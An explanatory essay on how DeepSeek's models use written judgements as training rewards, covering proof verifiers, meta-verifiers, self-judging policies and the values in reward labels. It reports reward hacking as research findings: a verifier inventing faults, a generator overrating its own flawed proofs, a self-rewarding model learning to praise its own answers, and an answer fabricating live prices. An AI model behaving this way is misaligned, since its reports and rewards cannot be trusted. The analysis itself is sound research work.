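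A developer can estimate how much voting will help by running the judge twice on each labelled item. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, both judgements will be right on 64% of items if its errors are independent and all items are equally hard, and on 80% if it always gives the same answer to the same item. Voting can therefore help a great deal if the measured share is near 64%, but hardly at all if it is near 80%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) extends this idea to bounds on the accuracy of a majority vote between two options, for any number of judgements.

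Benchmarks may understate how much repetition a judge needs in training, where all the answers in a group come from one model and may be very similar. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's verdict changes when two answers swap places. A March 2025 version of V3 was inconsistent on 15.7% of pairs when the answers came from six models of different ability, and on 46.7% when they all came from one model.

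More votes would make these verdicts more consistent, but they would also amplify any small bias the judgements share. In the earlier example of a judge that scores answers 7 or 8, suppose the two answers are equally good and B gets more 8s only because it is longer. With one judgement, the scores tie 46% of the time, and the pair then gives GRPO no training signal. With 32 judgements, the longer answer wins about 99% of the time, so GRPO almost always rewards length.

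## How DeepSeek's later models use written judgements as rewards

Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with DeepSeek-GRM's scores and saw its slowness as an obstacle to doing so at scale. DeepSeek has since described three models that learned from written judgements: DeepSeekMath-V2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in late 2025, and DeepSeek-V4 in 2026.

A judge can rank answers perfectly and still give misleading rewards, because GRPO uses the distances between scores. Suppose three answers deserve 6, 7 and 8. With those scores, GRPO would make the worst answer less likely and the best more likely, and the middle one would have an advantage of 0. If the judge scores them 5, 8 and 9 instead, the ranking is still right, but the middle answer has an advantage of +0.39, so training makes an average answer more likely.

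*R3* (2025) reports a result that may reflect this problem. It compares policies trained on a generative judge's scores using GRPO with policies trained using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and doesn't need numerical advantages. With reward models of similar size, DPO generally gave stronger and more stable results. *R3* attributes this to poorly calibrated scores, but it leaves better calibration to future work, so the explanation is untested.

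### Grading proofs in ordinary language

No simple program can check a mathematical proof written in ordinary language. Comparing final answers isn't enough, because a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof rather than a number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model called the verifier to grade such proofs, then used its grades as rewards for a model called the generator, which writes them.

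The researchers wrote one rubric for all problems. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally correct proof with minor errors or missing details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or severe gap scores 0. A proof that relies on a result from a paper must also prove that result. The verifier reads the problem, the proof and the rubric, then writes an analysis of any faults it finds, followed by a score.

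For training data, the researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning, with this reward for each analysis:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

Here $s$ is the expert's score, $s'$ is the verifier's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. If the expert gives a proof 0.5, the verifier's reward is 1 for a score of 0.5 and 0.5 for a score of 0 or 1. SPCT penalizes every wrong score for a single answer equally, so this reward carries more information about the size of the error.

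### Checking whether the faults are real

Both rewards depend only on the score. Shao and colleagues point out that a verifier can therefore earn the full reward for assessing a flawed proof if it gives the right score, even when the fault it describes is invented.

Their remedy is a meta-verifier, a model that critiques the verifier's analysis. The researchers trained it to match experts' ratings of a set of analyses. It gives an analysis 0 if every fault listed is imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. It gives 1 if none are, provided the analysis is accurately worded and its score fits the faults it lists. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

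Suppose a proof shows that $n^2 + n$ is even when $n$ is even, then covers the odd case only with the remark that it is similar. An expert gives the proof 0.5 because it omits details. The table shows the reward for each of four possible analyses.

| Analysis | Verifier's score | Reward without the meta-verifier | Meta-verifier's rating | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the missing case | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
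| Reports the missing case and an imaginary error | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an imaginary error | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no faults | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, under which it must accept an analysis that reports no faults even if the proof has obvious errors. The meta-verifier therefore discourages false reports of errors, but only the comparison with the expert's score penalises missed errors.

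After the meta-verifier was added to training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses on a validation set rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier produced both these ratings and the training reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write whatever the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better analyses. The verifier could also have raised its rating by reporting fewer faults, although it would have lost accuracy on flawed proofs if it had stopped reporting faults altogether. Shao and colleagues do not give a figure for the accuracy of the scores.

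The unchanged accuracy suggests that a judge's critiques can improve without its scores improving. A correct score is therefore weak evidence that the critique behind it is true. SPCT has no comparable check in training, and its meta reward model learned only to predict whether the scores match the label. The two ideas are similar, but Shao and colleagues do not cite Liu and colleagues' paper, so one may not have come from the other.

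### Training the generator

The generator receives the verifier's score for each proof as a reward. Shao and colleagues found that when it also had to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore added a reward for accurate self-assessment:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big), \qquad R_Z = \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

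$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, written $s$ in the formula for $R_Z$, and $s'$ is the generator's score for its own proof. $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the generator's self-assessment in the same way that the meta-verifier rates the verifier. A generator that writes a proof that scores 0 and accurately explains why it fails receives a reward of 0.24. If it gives the same proof a perfect score, it receives 0. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1.

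The reward for accurate self-assessment matters most on problems the generator can't solve. Suppose all four proofs in a group score 0. Without this term, all four rewards would be 0 and the generator would learn nothing from the group. With it, if two of the self-assessments are accurate and two claim success, the rewards are 0.24, 0.24, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

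The generator's prompt also contains the rubric and a warning that begins "If you cheat, we will know". Shao and colleagues tell the generator how its reward works so that it will look for faults and fix them before finishing.

### Labels without people

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and expert labels took longer to produce. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

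1. The verifier writes $n$ separate analyses of each proof.
2. For every analysis that reports faults, the meta-verifier writes $m$ assessments, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

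Unlike a majority vote, this procedure can find errors that the verifier usually misses, as long as the meta-verifier can recognise them once they are reported. Suppose a proof has a subtle error that the verifier detects in 20% of its analyses. With 16 independent analyses, a majority would almost never report the error, but at least one would do so about 97% of the time. If $k$ is 1, one confirmed report is enough.

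Neither model can correct for an error that the verifier never detects. The proof then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier is trained to treat such proofs as correct. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts when checked, but they don't report the agreement rate, the values of $n$, $m$ and $k$, or how many proofs the experts labelled in the earlier rounds.

Human experts graded the final model's best proofs in three competitions. They judged that it solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. Because people gave the final grades, these results are good evidence that written judgements can train a policy. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini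 2.5 Pro on 91 of DeepSeek's own problems is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's verifier graded the proofs.

The competition results also required a great deal of judging. For each hard problem, the model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 in total. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. This much judging is evidently practical for a few competition problems, but Shao and colleagues don't report how much computation judging took during training.

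### Rubrics for general tasks in DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek (2025) announced DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December as a reasoning model built for agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, describes training on general tasks using a generative reward model with rubrics for each prompt. This brings written judgements into the training of a general-purpose policy. But DeepSeek has not published the rubrics or said who writes them, and it is unclear which labels, if any, the reward model learned from.

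The rubric for proofs is the same for every problem, whereas a rubric for one prompt can include requirements specific to it. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes how to train a model that searches for sources and writes long answers, shows how such a rubric can produce a reward. A judge model gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the criteria's weights determine how much each mark counts. With $K$ criteria and weights that add up to 1, the score is

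$$S(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J(r_k, y)$$

where $r_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ is its weight and $J$ is the judge's mark.

For the question about the sky, a rubric might give 0.5 for correct physics, 0.3 for language that suits a ten-year-old and 0.2 for brevity. A correct and simple explanation that is a little too long would score 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. Rayleigh's formula on its own would score 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. The scores for each criterion show why the totals differ, and a developer who thinks 0.7 is too high can change the weights.

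According to *DR Tulu*, concrete criteria reduce the influence of the judge's biases and make scores more consistent between runs. This is plausible for a criterion such as "mentions that air scatters blue light more", but less so for "is engaging", because the judge still has to decide what counts as engaging. DeepSeek does not say whether V3.2's judge marks each criterion separately or reads the whole rubric and gives one score.

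### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes preview versions of two models. DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases where a program can check the answer. For tasks that are hard to verify, it has replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model and "rubric-guided RL data".

The policy model also acts as the judge, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train it both to generate responses and to judge them. According to DeepSeek, this brings the model's reasoning into its judgements and makes the scores "highly robust". DeepSeek also claims better performance with only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". It gives no figures for these claims.

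Training presumably mixes two kinds of exercise. In one, the model writes several answers to a prompt and is rewarded according to its own judgements of them. In the other, it judges answers that already have human labels and is rewarded for agreeing with the labels, as in SPCT. DeepSeek doesn't confirm this. It also doesn't say whether the judge changes with every policy update or whether an older copy does the judging for a while, which would give the policy a fixed target.

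The final V4 model learns from these judgements only indirectly. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using GRPO. It then trains a single student to imitate more than ten of them through on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and at each token, training compares its probabilities for all possible next tokens with those of the specialists. The loss is

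$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. No judge scores the student's answers in this stage, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning in V3.2's pipeline. If a specialist has learned to exploit its own judgement, the student can inherit the habit, but it has no judge to exploit any further.

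| | DeepSeekMath-V2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task of the judge | Proofs | General tasks | Tasks that are hard to verify |
| Author of the criteria | DeepSeek's researchers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Judge | A verifier | A generative reward model | The policy model |
| Outside labels | Expert scores for proofs and analyses, then automatic labels | Not disclosed | A "minimal set" of human annotations |
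| Main gaps in the account | Number of expert labels; accuracy of the verifier | The rubrics; the judge's training | The rubrics; number and type of annotations; effect on the policy |

DeepSeek does not mention SPCT or cite any earlier reward model when describing V4's judge. V4's judge and DeepSeek-GRM are both called generative reward models and trained with reinforcement learning, but other developers also use that name and method. The phrase "rubric-guided data" also suggests that the criteria for V4's judge come with the prompts, whereas DeepSeek-GRM writes its own for each set of answers.

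In a test on formal mathematics, DeepSeek had V4 write solutions in ordinary language and filtered them by self-verification, citing earlier work by Shao and colleagues. It gave the remaining solutions as guidance to an agent that wrote proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. DeepSeek used the model's own judgement only to choose which ideas to try, so the model's mistakes could waste effort but could not make a false proof pass.

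### Errors that the judge and the policy share

When a policy judges its own answers to open-ended tasks, no program corrects its mistakes. Suppose it usually dates a treaty to 1658, when the correct year is 1648, and that three of its four answers to a question about the treaty give the wrong year. If it makes the same mistake as a judge, it might score the wrong answers 8 each and the correct one 4. Each wrong answer then has an advantage of +0.58 and the correct one −1.73, so training strengthens the error. A judge with the correct date could reverse the scores, giving the correct answer an advantage of +1.73.

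A separate judge can also share a policy's errors, as V3 probably did with R1, but the overlap is about as large as it can be when the same model is both policy and judge. A rubric helps the judge catch a wrong date if it includes the correct year, but not if it only lists "historical accuracy" as a criterion.

The judge's standards can also drift, because updates that change how the model answers also change how it judges. Suppose it slightly overrates confident answers. Training makes its answers more confident, and it may come to see that level of confidence as normal and reward still more. In a simple model of this, with $b_t$ as the size of the bias after round $t$,

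$$b_{t+1} = (1 + g - h)\,b_t$$

where $g$ is the growth from this feedback and $h$ is the correction from outside labels. If $g$ is 0.2 and there are no labels, the bias is about six times as large after ten rounds. If labels make $h$ equal to 0.3, it falls to about a third of its original size. Real biases won't follow such a neat rule, but it shows why the number of human annotations alone doesn't settle whether V4 has enough. A few labels could be sufficient if they cover the biases that feedback would amplify. A large set that never tests for excessive confidence would not help with this one.

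Researchers have seen related failures when models learn from their own signals without labels. One method samples many answers to a problem and rewards those that agree with the majority. If 60% of the samples give the same wrong answer, training pushes that share towards 100%. Methods of this kind often improve models early in training, but several studies have found reward hacking and collapse.

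### Sixty runs without criteria

An experiment from October 2026 removed nearly every constraint on a self-judging model. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model from Alibaba, on 2,400 prompts. Most concerned the model itself, including its possible feelings, and others posed moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria, and GRPO trained it on that reward. Each group contained 16 answers, and each run lasted 600 steps.

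Thirty runs used a plain request for a grade. The other 30 told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

All 60 models ended up somewhat different. Some claimed human-like feelings, one became a "Party loyalist", and another produced strings of hyphenated words. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained versions gave other identities, including Llama-3 and the "Guardian Angel of China". Many also said they were conscious or had feelings, which the untrained model had always denied. Some of those claims mean little, because many of the trained models tended to answer "yes" to any question.

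In one run, the model learned to include praise of its own work in its answer, such as "a full Band 10/10". The script rewarded the rating itself only for being valid, so choosing a high number did not directly increase the reward. But self-praise could still increase it, because an answer that raised the later rating received more reward.

Runs that used the same version of the request differed mainly in their random sampling. A plausible explanation is that chance decided which answers got slightly higher ratings early on, and training then made the model more likely both to give those answers and to rate them highly. The untrained model's ratings contained little information that could have counteracted this. When asked for a grade in a test before training, it gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those 71 were 9s.

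Zhong calls the work "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately. The experiment doesn't show that a rubric would have prevented the divergence, which would require comparing runs that differ only in whether they have one. It also doesn't show that V4 has the same problem, since V4 is far larger, has rubrics and at least some human labels, and learns from tasks that mostly have better and worse answers. The experiment is most useful as an example of how little a model's own approval constrains it without other checks.

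### The case for training them together

A fixed judge has a different weakness, because the policy can learn during training which errors the judge misses. Shao and colleagues found that a stronger generator wrote proofs whose faults the verifier could miss in a single attempt, and they trained the next verifier on these proofs. A judge that improves at the same pace as the policy may be harder to exploit than a fixed one.

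DeepSeekMath-V2 couples the verifier and the proof generator less tightly than V4 appears to. In each round, DeepSeek trained the verifier first, then trained a copy of it to write proofs. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined both skills. The two models therefore share what they have learned, but the verifier is trained on new labels before the generator learns from it again.

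A large general-purpose model may also be the best judge available. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares judges on five reward-model benchmarks, where DeepSeek-V3.2 averages 86.4 and DeepSeek-GRM-16B averages 65.2. V3.2 is much larger and newer, so the 21-point gap is weak evidence about SPCT. But it shows how much judging quality a developer might lose by keeping a small specialist as the judge of a much stronger policy.

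Shao and colleagues also provide some evidence that a model can learn to judge its own work. The trained generator revised its proofs of problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist up to seven times, stopping when it gave itself full marks. The average quality of the proofs rose with the number of attempts allowed. When the generator repeated this process 32 times per problem, the proof it scored highest was significantly better than the average. The verifier graded the proofs in both comparisons, so the results would not reveal an error that the two models shared. But Shao and colleagues report that, on the competition problems the generator didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

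This success may not carry over to V4's open-ended tasks. A proof either contains a given fault or doesn't, and the generator had to match scores that originally came from experts. When a model rates the style of its own essay highly, the rating may only reflect a preference. The meta-verifier checks whether a reported fault is real, which has no clear answer for an essay.

DeepSeek has not published a direct comparison for V4 between training a policy with a judge that changes alongside it and training with a frozen copy of that judge. Such a test would start both policies from the same model and use the same prompts, rubrics and human labels. People would then compare the answers without knowing which policy wrote them.

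## What values the principles contain and where they come from

Suppose a user asks for today's price of a stock and the model has no access to live data. It can admit this, which is honest, or give a plausible number, which looks more like what the user asked for. A judge that scores both answers has to put either honesty or apparent responsiveness first, and the model will learn the same priority from the rewards.

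A principle has value content if a judge can use it to decide which of two conflicting goods should take priority. An example is "Admit that you don't know the current price, even if the user wants a number." "The answer should be accurate" has no value content because it describes a quality of any good answer and doesn't specify what to do when no accurate number is available.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe the same gap in lists of principles. In their example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. Three principles apply: be accurate, refer the user to experts, and reduce the user's anxiety. An annotator who ranks reassurance first may prefer an answer that tells the user to relax, while one who ranks accuracy first may prefer an answer that names possible illnesses. Both annotators accept all three principles, so the principles alone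 don't explain their different preferences. Buyl and colleagues call this room for judgement "alignment discretion".

It makes more sense to look for values in the wording of each principle than in its weight. Weights complicate the definition because every weighted list settles conflicts between goods in a limited sense. When DeepSeek-GRM gives readability 30% and efficiency 10%, for example, it sets how much each counts relative to the other. But the code that extracts the scores ignores the weights, and few people would call a preference for readable code a value.

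### The published principles

DeepSeek has published very few principles written by its judge. Liu and colleagues print five judgements, and the model card has a sixth, about a riddle. The six judgements contain 21 distinct principles.

| Query | Judgements | Different principles | Name an ordinary quality | Have value content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience revision guide | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
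| JavaScript function | 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Cryptocurrency advice | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1, borderline |
| Number riddle | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 21 | 20 | 1, borderline |

The 20 ordinary principles include the depth of the analogies in the revision guide, the handling of edge cases in the code and the clarity of the explanation in the riddle. The borderline principle, "risk disclosure", requires a clear warning about the risks of investing in cryptocurrencies. The user hadn't asked for a warning, so this principle puts protecting the user slightly ahead of brevity, though few users would object to one sentence of caution.

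The criteria that people at DeepSeek wrote are similar. The main prompt has four general criteria. A separate prompt for training on single answers keeps one of them, instruction adherence, and adds clarity and accuracy. The model card's sample list for an Excel question adds four more. All ten name ordinary qualities. The rubric for mathematical proofs covers only rigour. The prompt behind R1's helpfulness labels comes closest to expressing a value, because it ranks asking about an ambiguous request above guessing what it means.

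This count is weak evidence about what DeepSeek-GRM writes when values are at stake, because none of the four queries involves a harmful request or a moral or political question. DeepSeek has released the model's weights, so anyone could run it on a few hundred dangerous requests and count how often it writes a principle about harm.

If the judge applied the general criterion "instruction adherence" literally, it would favour obedience over safety, though the criterion mentions neither. An answer that meets none of the user's instructions gets 1 or 2 points, and a refusal to write a phishing email meets none of them. DeepSeek-GRM-27B still picks the answer labelled as better in 88.0% of the Safety pairs in Reward Bench, so it must be using some standard that the general criteria don't contain.

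### The cryptocurrency case

Only one published judgement involves a clear conflict between honesty and doing what the user asked. The user wanted a table of five little-known coins priced under a dollar, with real-time prices, support and resistance levels, and target prices. The assistant produced one, and the user replied that the real-time prices were wrong.

One candidate answer apologises, says it has no access to real-time data, and explains how to find and analyse the prices. The other apologises, lists "updated real-time prices" for five coins, such as $0.63 for Tezos, notes that accuracy is hard to ensure, and recommends some price-tracking sites. DeepSeek-GRM scored the first answer 7 and the second 5, although the second was labelled as the better answer.

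These are the judge's six principles, with its own assessment of the answers.

| Principle | Weight | Stronger answer according to the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of real-time prices | 30% | Price list |
| Guidance on analysis techniques | 20% | Admission |
| Updated table | 15% | Price list |
| Clarity and structure | 15% | Admission |
| Risk disclosure | 10% | Both include it |
| Recommended resources | 10% | Both include them |

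No principle mentions honesty. The first one requires accurate current prices, which neither answer could reliably supply without live data, and it doesn't cover what an answer should do when that data is missing. The critique praises the price list for accuracy, although nothing in the conversation supports its numbers. It also credits both answers with a warning about risk, although only the price list contains one.

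The weights also point the other way. The price list is stronger on principles worth 45%, and the admission on principles worth 35%. Suppose the stronger answer gets 9 on each of these principles, the weaker one gets 3, and both get 8 on the remaining two. The admission then scores

$$0.45(3) + 0.35(9) + 0.2(8) = 6.1$$

and the price list scores 6.7. Different marks could reverse this order, but the written assessment gives no obvious reason for a two-point lead in favour of the admission.

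There are at least two possible explanations for that lead. The judge may favour honesty without having written that down, or it may have rewarded the admission's long list of steps, which is unrelated to honesty. The judgement fits the second explanation better, since it praises the "comprehensive guide" and doesn't criticise the invented prices.

Liu and colleagues present the case as a failure, which they attribute to the judge's inability to apply principles such as checking real-time data, and to weights that may be unbalanced. The judge's verdict didn't match the label, but a developer who wants an honest model would probably prefer the verdict. Labels can also be mistaken. When Liu and colleagues examined ten of the judge's errors on each benchmark, their annotator disagreed with some of the labels, though they don't list this case among those.

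### Values from the labels

The reward in equation 5 depends only on whether the judge's scores match the label, so SPCT itself favours neither honesty nor compliance. If the cryptocurrency query had been in the training data, the judge would have received −1 for preferring the admission and +1 for preferring the price list.

Reversing the labels makes this precise. Take a pair of answers and a group of judgements without ties. If the label switches to the other answer, every +1 becomes −1 and every −1 becomes +1. The mean changes sign and the standard deviation $\sigma$ stays the same, so each judgement's advantage becomes

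$$\frac{-\hat r_i - (-\bar r)}{\sigma} = -\,\frac{\hat r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Suppose three of four judgements favour the admission and one favours the price list. If the label agrees with the three, each has an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth has −1.73. Reversing the label reverses these signs, so training strongly reinforces the judgement that preferred invented prices, including whatever principles came before its scores. Ties and the penalty for drifting from the starting model don't reverse, but otherwise SPCT would train the model towards the opposite value as readily. This is an argument from the formula, as Liu and colleagues report no such experiment.

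The model can learn to prioritise one value over another only if the labels favour that value fairly consistently. If a share $q$ of the labels favours honesty when it conflicts with another value, a judgement that favours honesty receives an average reward of $2q - 1$. This is 0.4 when $q$ is 0.7, and zero when labellers are evenly split.

It therefore matters what the labellers rewarded. The best-documented case among DeepSeek's general preference datasets is UltraFeedback, in which the labeller was GPT-4. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected 63,967 instructions and, for each one, answers from four models out of a pool of 17. GPT-4 saw the four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on four aspects, with a written reason for every rating:

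- instruction-following, meaning how well the answer fits the user's goal and restrictions;
- truthfulness, meaning that it agrees with the instruction and with real-world knowledge;
- honesty, meaning that the model knows what it doesn't know and expresses its uncertainty;
- helpfulness, meaning that it gives useful and correct information.

The aspects include honesty but not harmlessness. In one version of their reward model, Cui and colleagues averaged the four ratings, which settles conflicts between them by weighting them equally. In the cryptocurrency case, the admission might get 2 for instruction-following, 5 for truthfulness, 5 for honesty and 3 for helpfulness, an average of 3.75. The price list might get 5, 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2.75. But if GPT-4 didn't notice that the prices were invented, the price list could get 5 for everything and win. What the reward model learns about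 honesty therefore depends on how well GPT-4 can detect fabrications.

*UltraFeedback* also contains written principles that express values. Under the one for honesty, a model should express doubt and "feel free to answer 'I don't know' if necessary". Cui and colleagues put these principles in the prompts of the models that wrote the answers, to make the answers more varied, but GPT-4 rated the answers using separate instructions.

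DeepSeek doesn't say who relabelled part of UltraFeedback or which standard they applied. It also used internal preference data that it doesn't describe. The MATH labels involve no value conflict, and OffsetBias, whose pairs are designed to counter common biases in judges, also contributes mainly to reliability. Liu and colleagues don't reproduce the annotators' instructions for any of the five public datasets.

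Even detailed instructions wouldn't fully determine the values in the labels. Buyl and colleagues studied two datasets of safety preferences and found that annotators often used their discretion arbitrarily. They also found that reward models trained on human preferences can closely reproduce the annotators' priorities among principles, but that the general-purpose models V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all weighed the principles significantly differently from people. This difference matters for R1 because V3 chose the preferred responses in R1's helpfulness data.

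### Harmlessness scores

DeepSeek's reward models seem to have learned much more about helpfulness than about harm from the labels. The table gives accuracy on the four parts of RMB for models all based on Gemma-2-27B. "Best of several" means picking the labelled answer from a longer list.

| Reward model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, best of several | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best of several |
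|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 83.0 | 64.0 | 51.0 | 33.6 |
| PairRM | 83.3 | 59.9 | 55.5 | 34.1 |
| CLoud | 81.1 | 64.7 | 66.1 | 41.7 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge | 78.5 | 55.8 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, fine-tuning only | 79.3 | 58.4 | 76.0 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, both stages | 80.5 | 62.3 | 76.1 | 57.0 |

The Bradley–Terry model, trained on nearly the same preference labels as DeepSeek-GRM, is among the best at identifying the more helpful answer but barely better than chance at identifying the less harmful one. This suggests that the labels contained no clear and consistent signal about harm.

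Reward models are more accurate on harmlessness when the text they write has more influence on the score. The two models that write nothing get 51.0% and 55.5% of the pairs right. CLoud, which writes a critique before returning a number, gets 66.1%. The judges whose verdict is part of the text get 73.9% to 76.1%. A plausible explanation is that language models have already learned a good deal about which requests are dangerous, and writing about the answers helps them use it in the verdict.

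This doesn't show that the principles are responsible. The text includes the critique as well as the principles, and LLM-as-a-Judge is also prompted for specific criteria. It must therefore trail DeepSeek-GRM by 6.2 points on the longer lists for another reason, perhaps because it trained only on pairs during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-GRM saw all the answers at once while the other judges compared them two at a time, but this doesn't explain the gap, because DeepSeek-GRM scores 57.5 when it also works in pairs.

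DeepSeek-GRM had most of its ability to judge harm before reinforcement learning from labels, which made little difference to it. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points on harmlessness pairs and by 2.8 on the longer harmlessness lists, compared with 3.9 on the longer helpfulness lists. On Reward Bench's Safety section, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 88.0%, and the judgements became slightly shorter.

Scalar models also did worse on Reward Bench's Safety section, but the exact figures are uncertain. The table lists 75.7 for the Bradley–Terry model and 52.3 for PairRM, but neither model's section scores match its stated total, so the rows may have been swapped. Either way, one of the two models scored well above chance, so the labels probably contained some information about safety.

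### The effect of mathematics data

Liu and colleagues also retrained DeepSeek-GRM without any of the data from MATH. The table shows the effect on Reward Bench.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 94.1 | 78.3 | 88.0 | 83.8 |
| 27 billion, no mathematics data | 96.1 | 70.4 | 85.3 | 82.5 |
| 16 billion | 90.8 | 74.3 | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| 16 billion, no mathematics data | 95.0 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 74.3 |

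Safety accuracy fell by 2.7 points in the larger judge and 7.8 in the smaller one, and in both it fell more than reasoning accuracy did. A label marking one solution to an algebra problem as correct can train a judge to read closely and reject an answer that only looks right, even though the label contains nothing about dangerous requests.

The Safety section tests for two opposite mistakes, so close reading helps. Some of its prompts come from Do-Not-Answer, a collection for testing a model's safeguards, and others from XSTest, which looks for exaggerated caution. A judge has to recognise that "How do I kill a process on my laptop?" is harmless, so part of a high Safety score reflects understanding rather than values.

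The mathematics data may also have helped by changing the balance of the training set. Without it, the other datasets made up a larger share, and accuracy on ordinary chat rose by 2.0 and 4.2 points. The 2.7-point fall in the larger judge's Safety score could be partly due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the smaller judge's fall.

### Values from the pretrained model

DeepSeek-GRM-27B starts from the pretrained version of Gemma-2-27B, before Google trained it to follow instructions. A model at that stage has already absorbed leanings from its training text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured whether reward models keep these leanings.

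Researchers tested ten leading reward models trained from either Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every possible one-token reply. They then compared the scores for two groups of words that psychologists use. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as freedom and success, and "communion" words concern relationships, such as love and friendship.

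Half of the 54 versions of the prompt asked about something good, and half about something bad, such as the worst thing ever. On the positive versions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. On the negative versions, the pattern reversed. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The effect was medium-sized. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models' word probabilities, and it persisted in reward models that they trained themselves on identical data. One of their two datasets was Skywork's, which DeepSeek also used.

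DeepSeek-GRM may therefore have inherited some of Gemma's leaning towards communion, which could lead it to give warm or supportive answers higher scores. The leaning may be weaker than in the models Christian and colleagues tested, because DeepSeek-GRM scores whole answers after writing critiques of them, and a preference for one word over another may have little effect on those scores.

The penalty for drifting gives such leanings a way to survive SPCT. Christian and colleagues state the standard result for training with a penalty of this kind. With $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, the ideal outcome gives a judgement $C$ the probability

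$$\pi(C) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(C)\,e^{\hat r(C)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\hat r$ is the reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two judgements of the same answers, dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi(C_1)}{\pi(C_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(C_1)}{\pi_0(C_2)}\,e^{(\hat r(C_1) - \hat r(C_2))/\beta}$$

If both judgements match the label, they earn the same reward and the last factor is 1. Suppose one judgement reaches the right verdict by praising an answer's warmth and the other by praising its respect for the user's independence. If the starting model was twice as likely to write the one about warmth, the trained model will be too. The labels determine which answer should win, but when several sets of principles lead to that verdict, how often the judge writes each set depends on how likely the starting model was to write it. DeepSeek's actual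 training only approximates this ideal.

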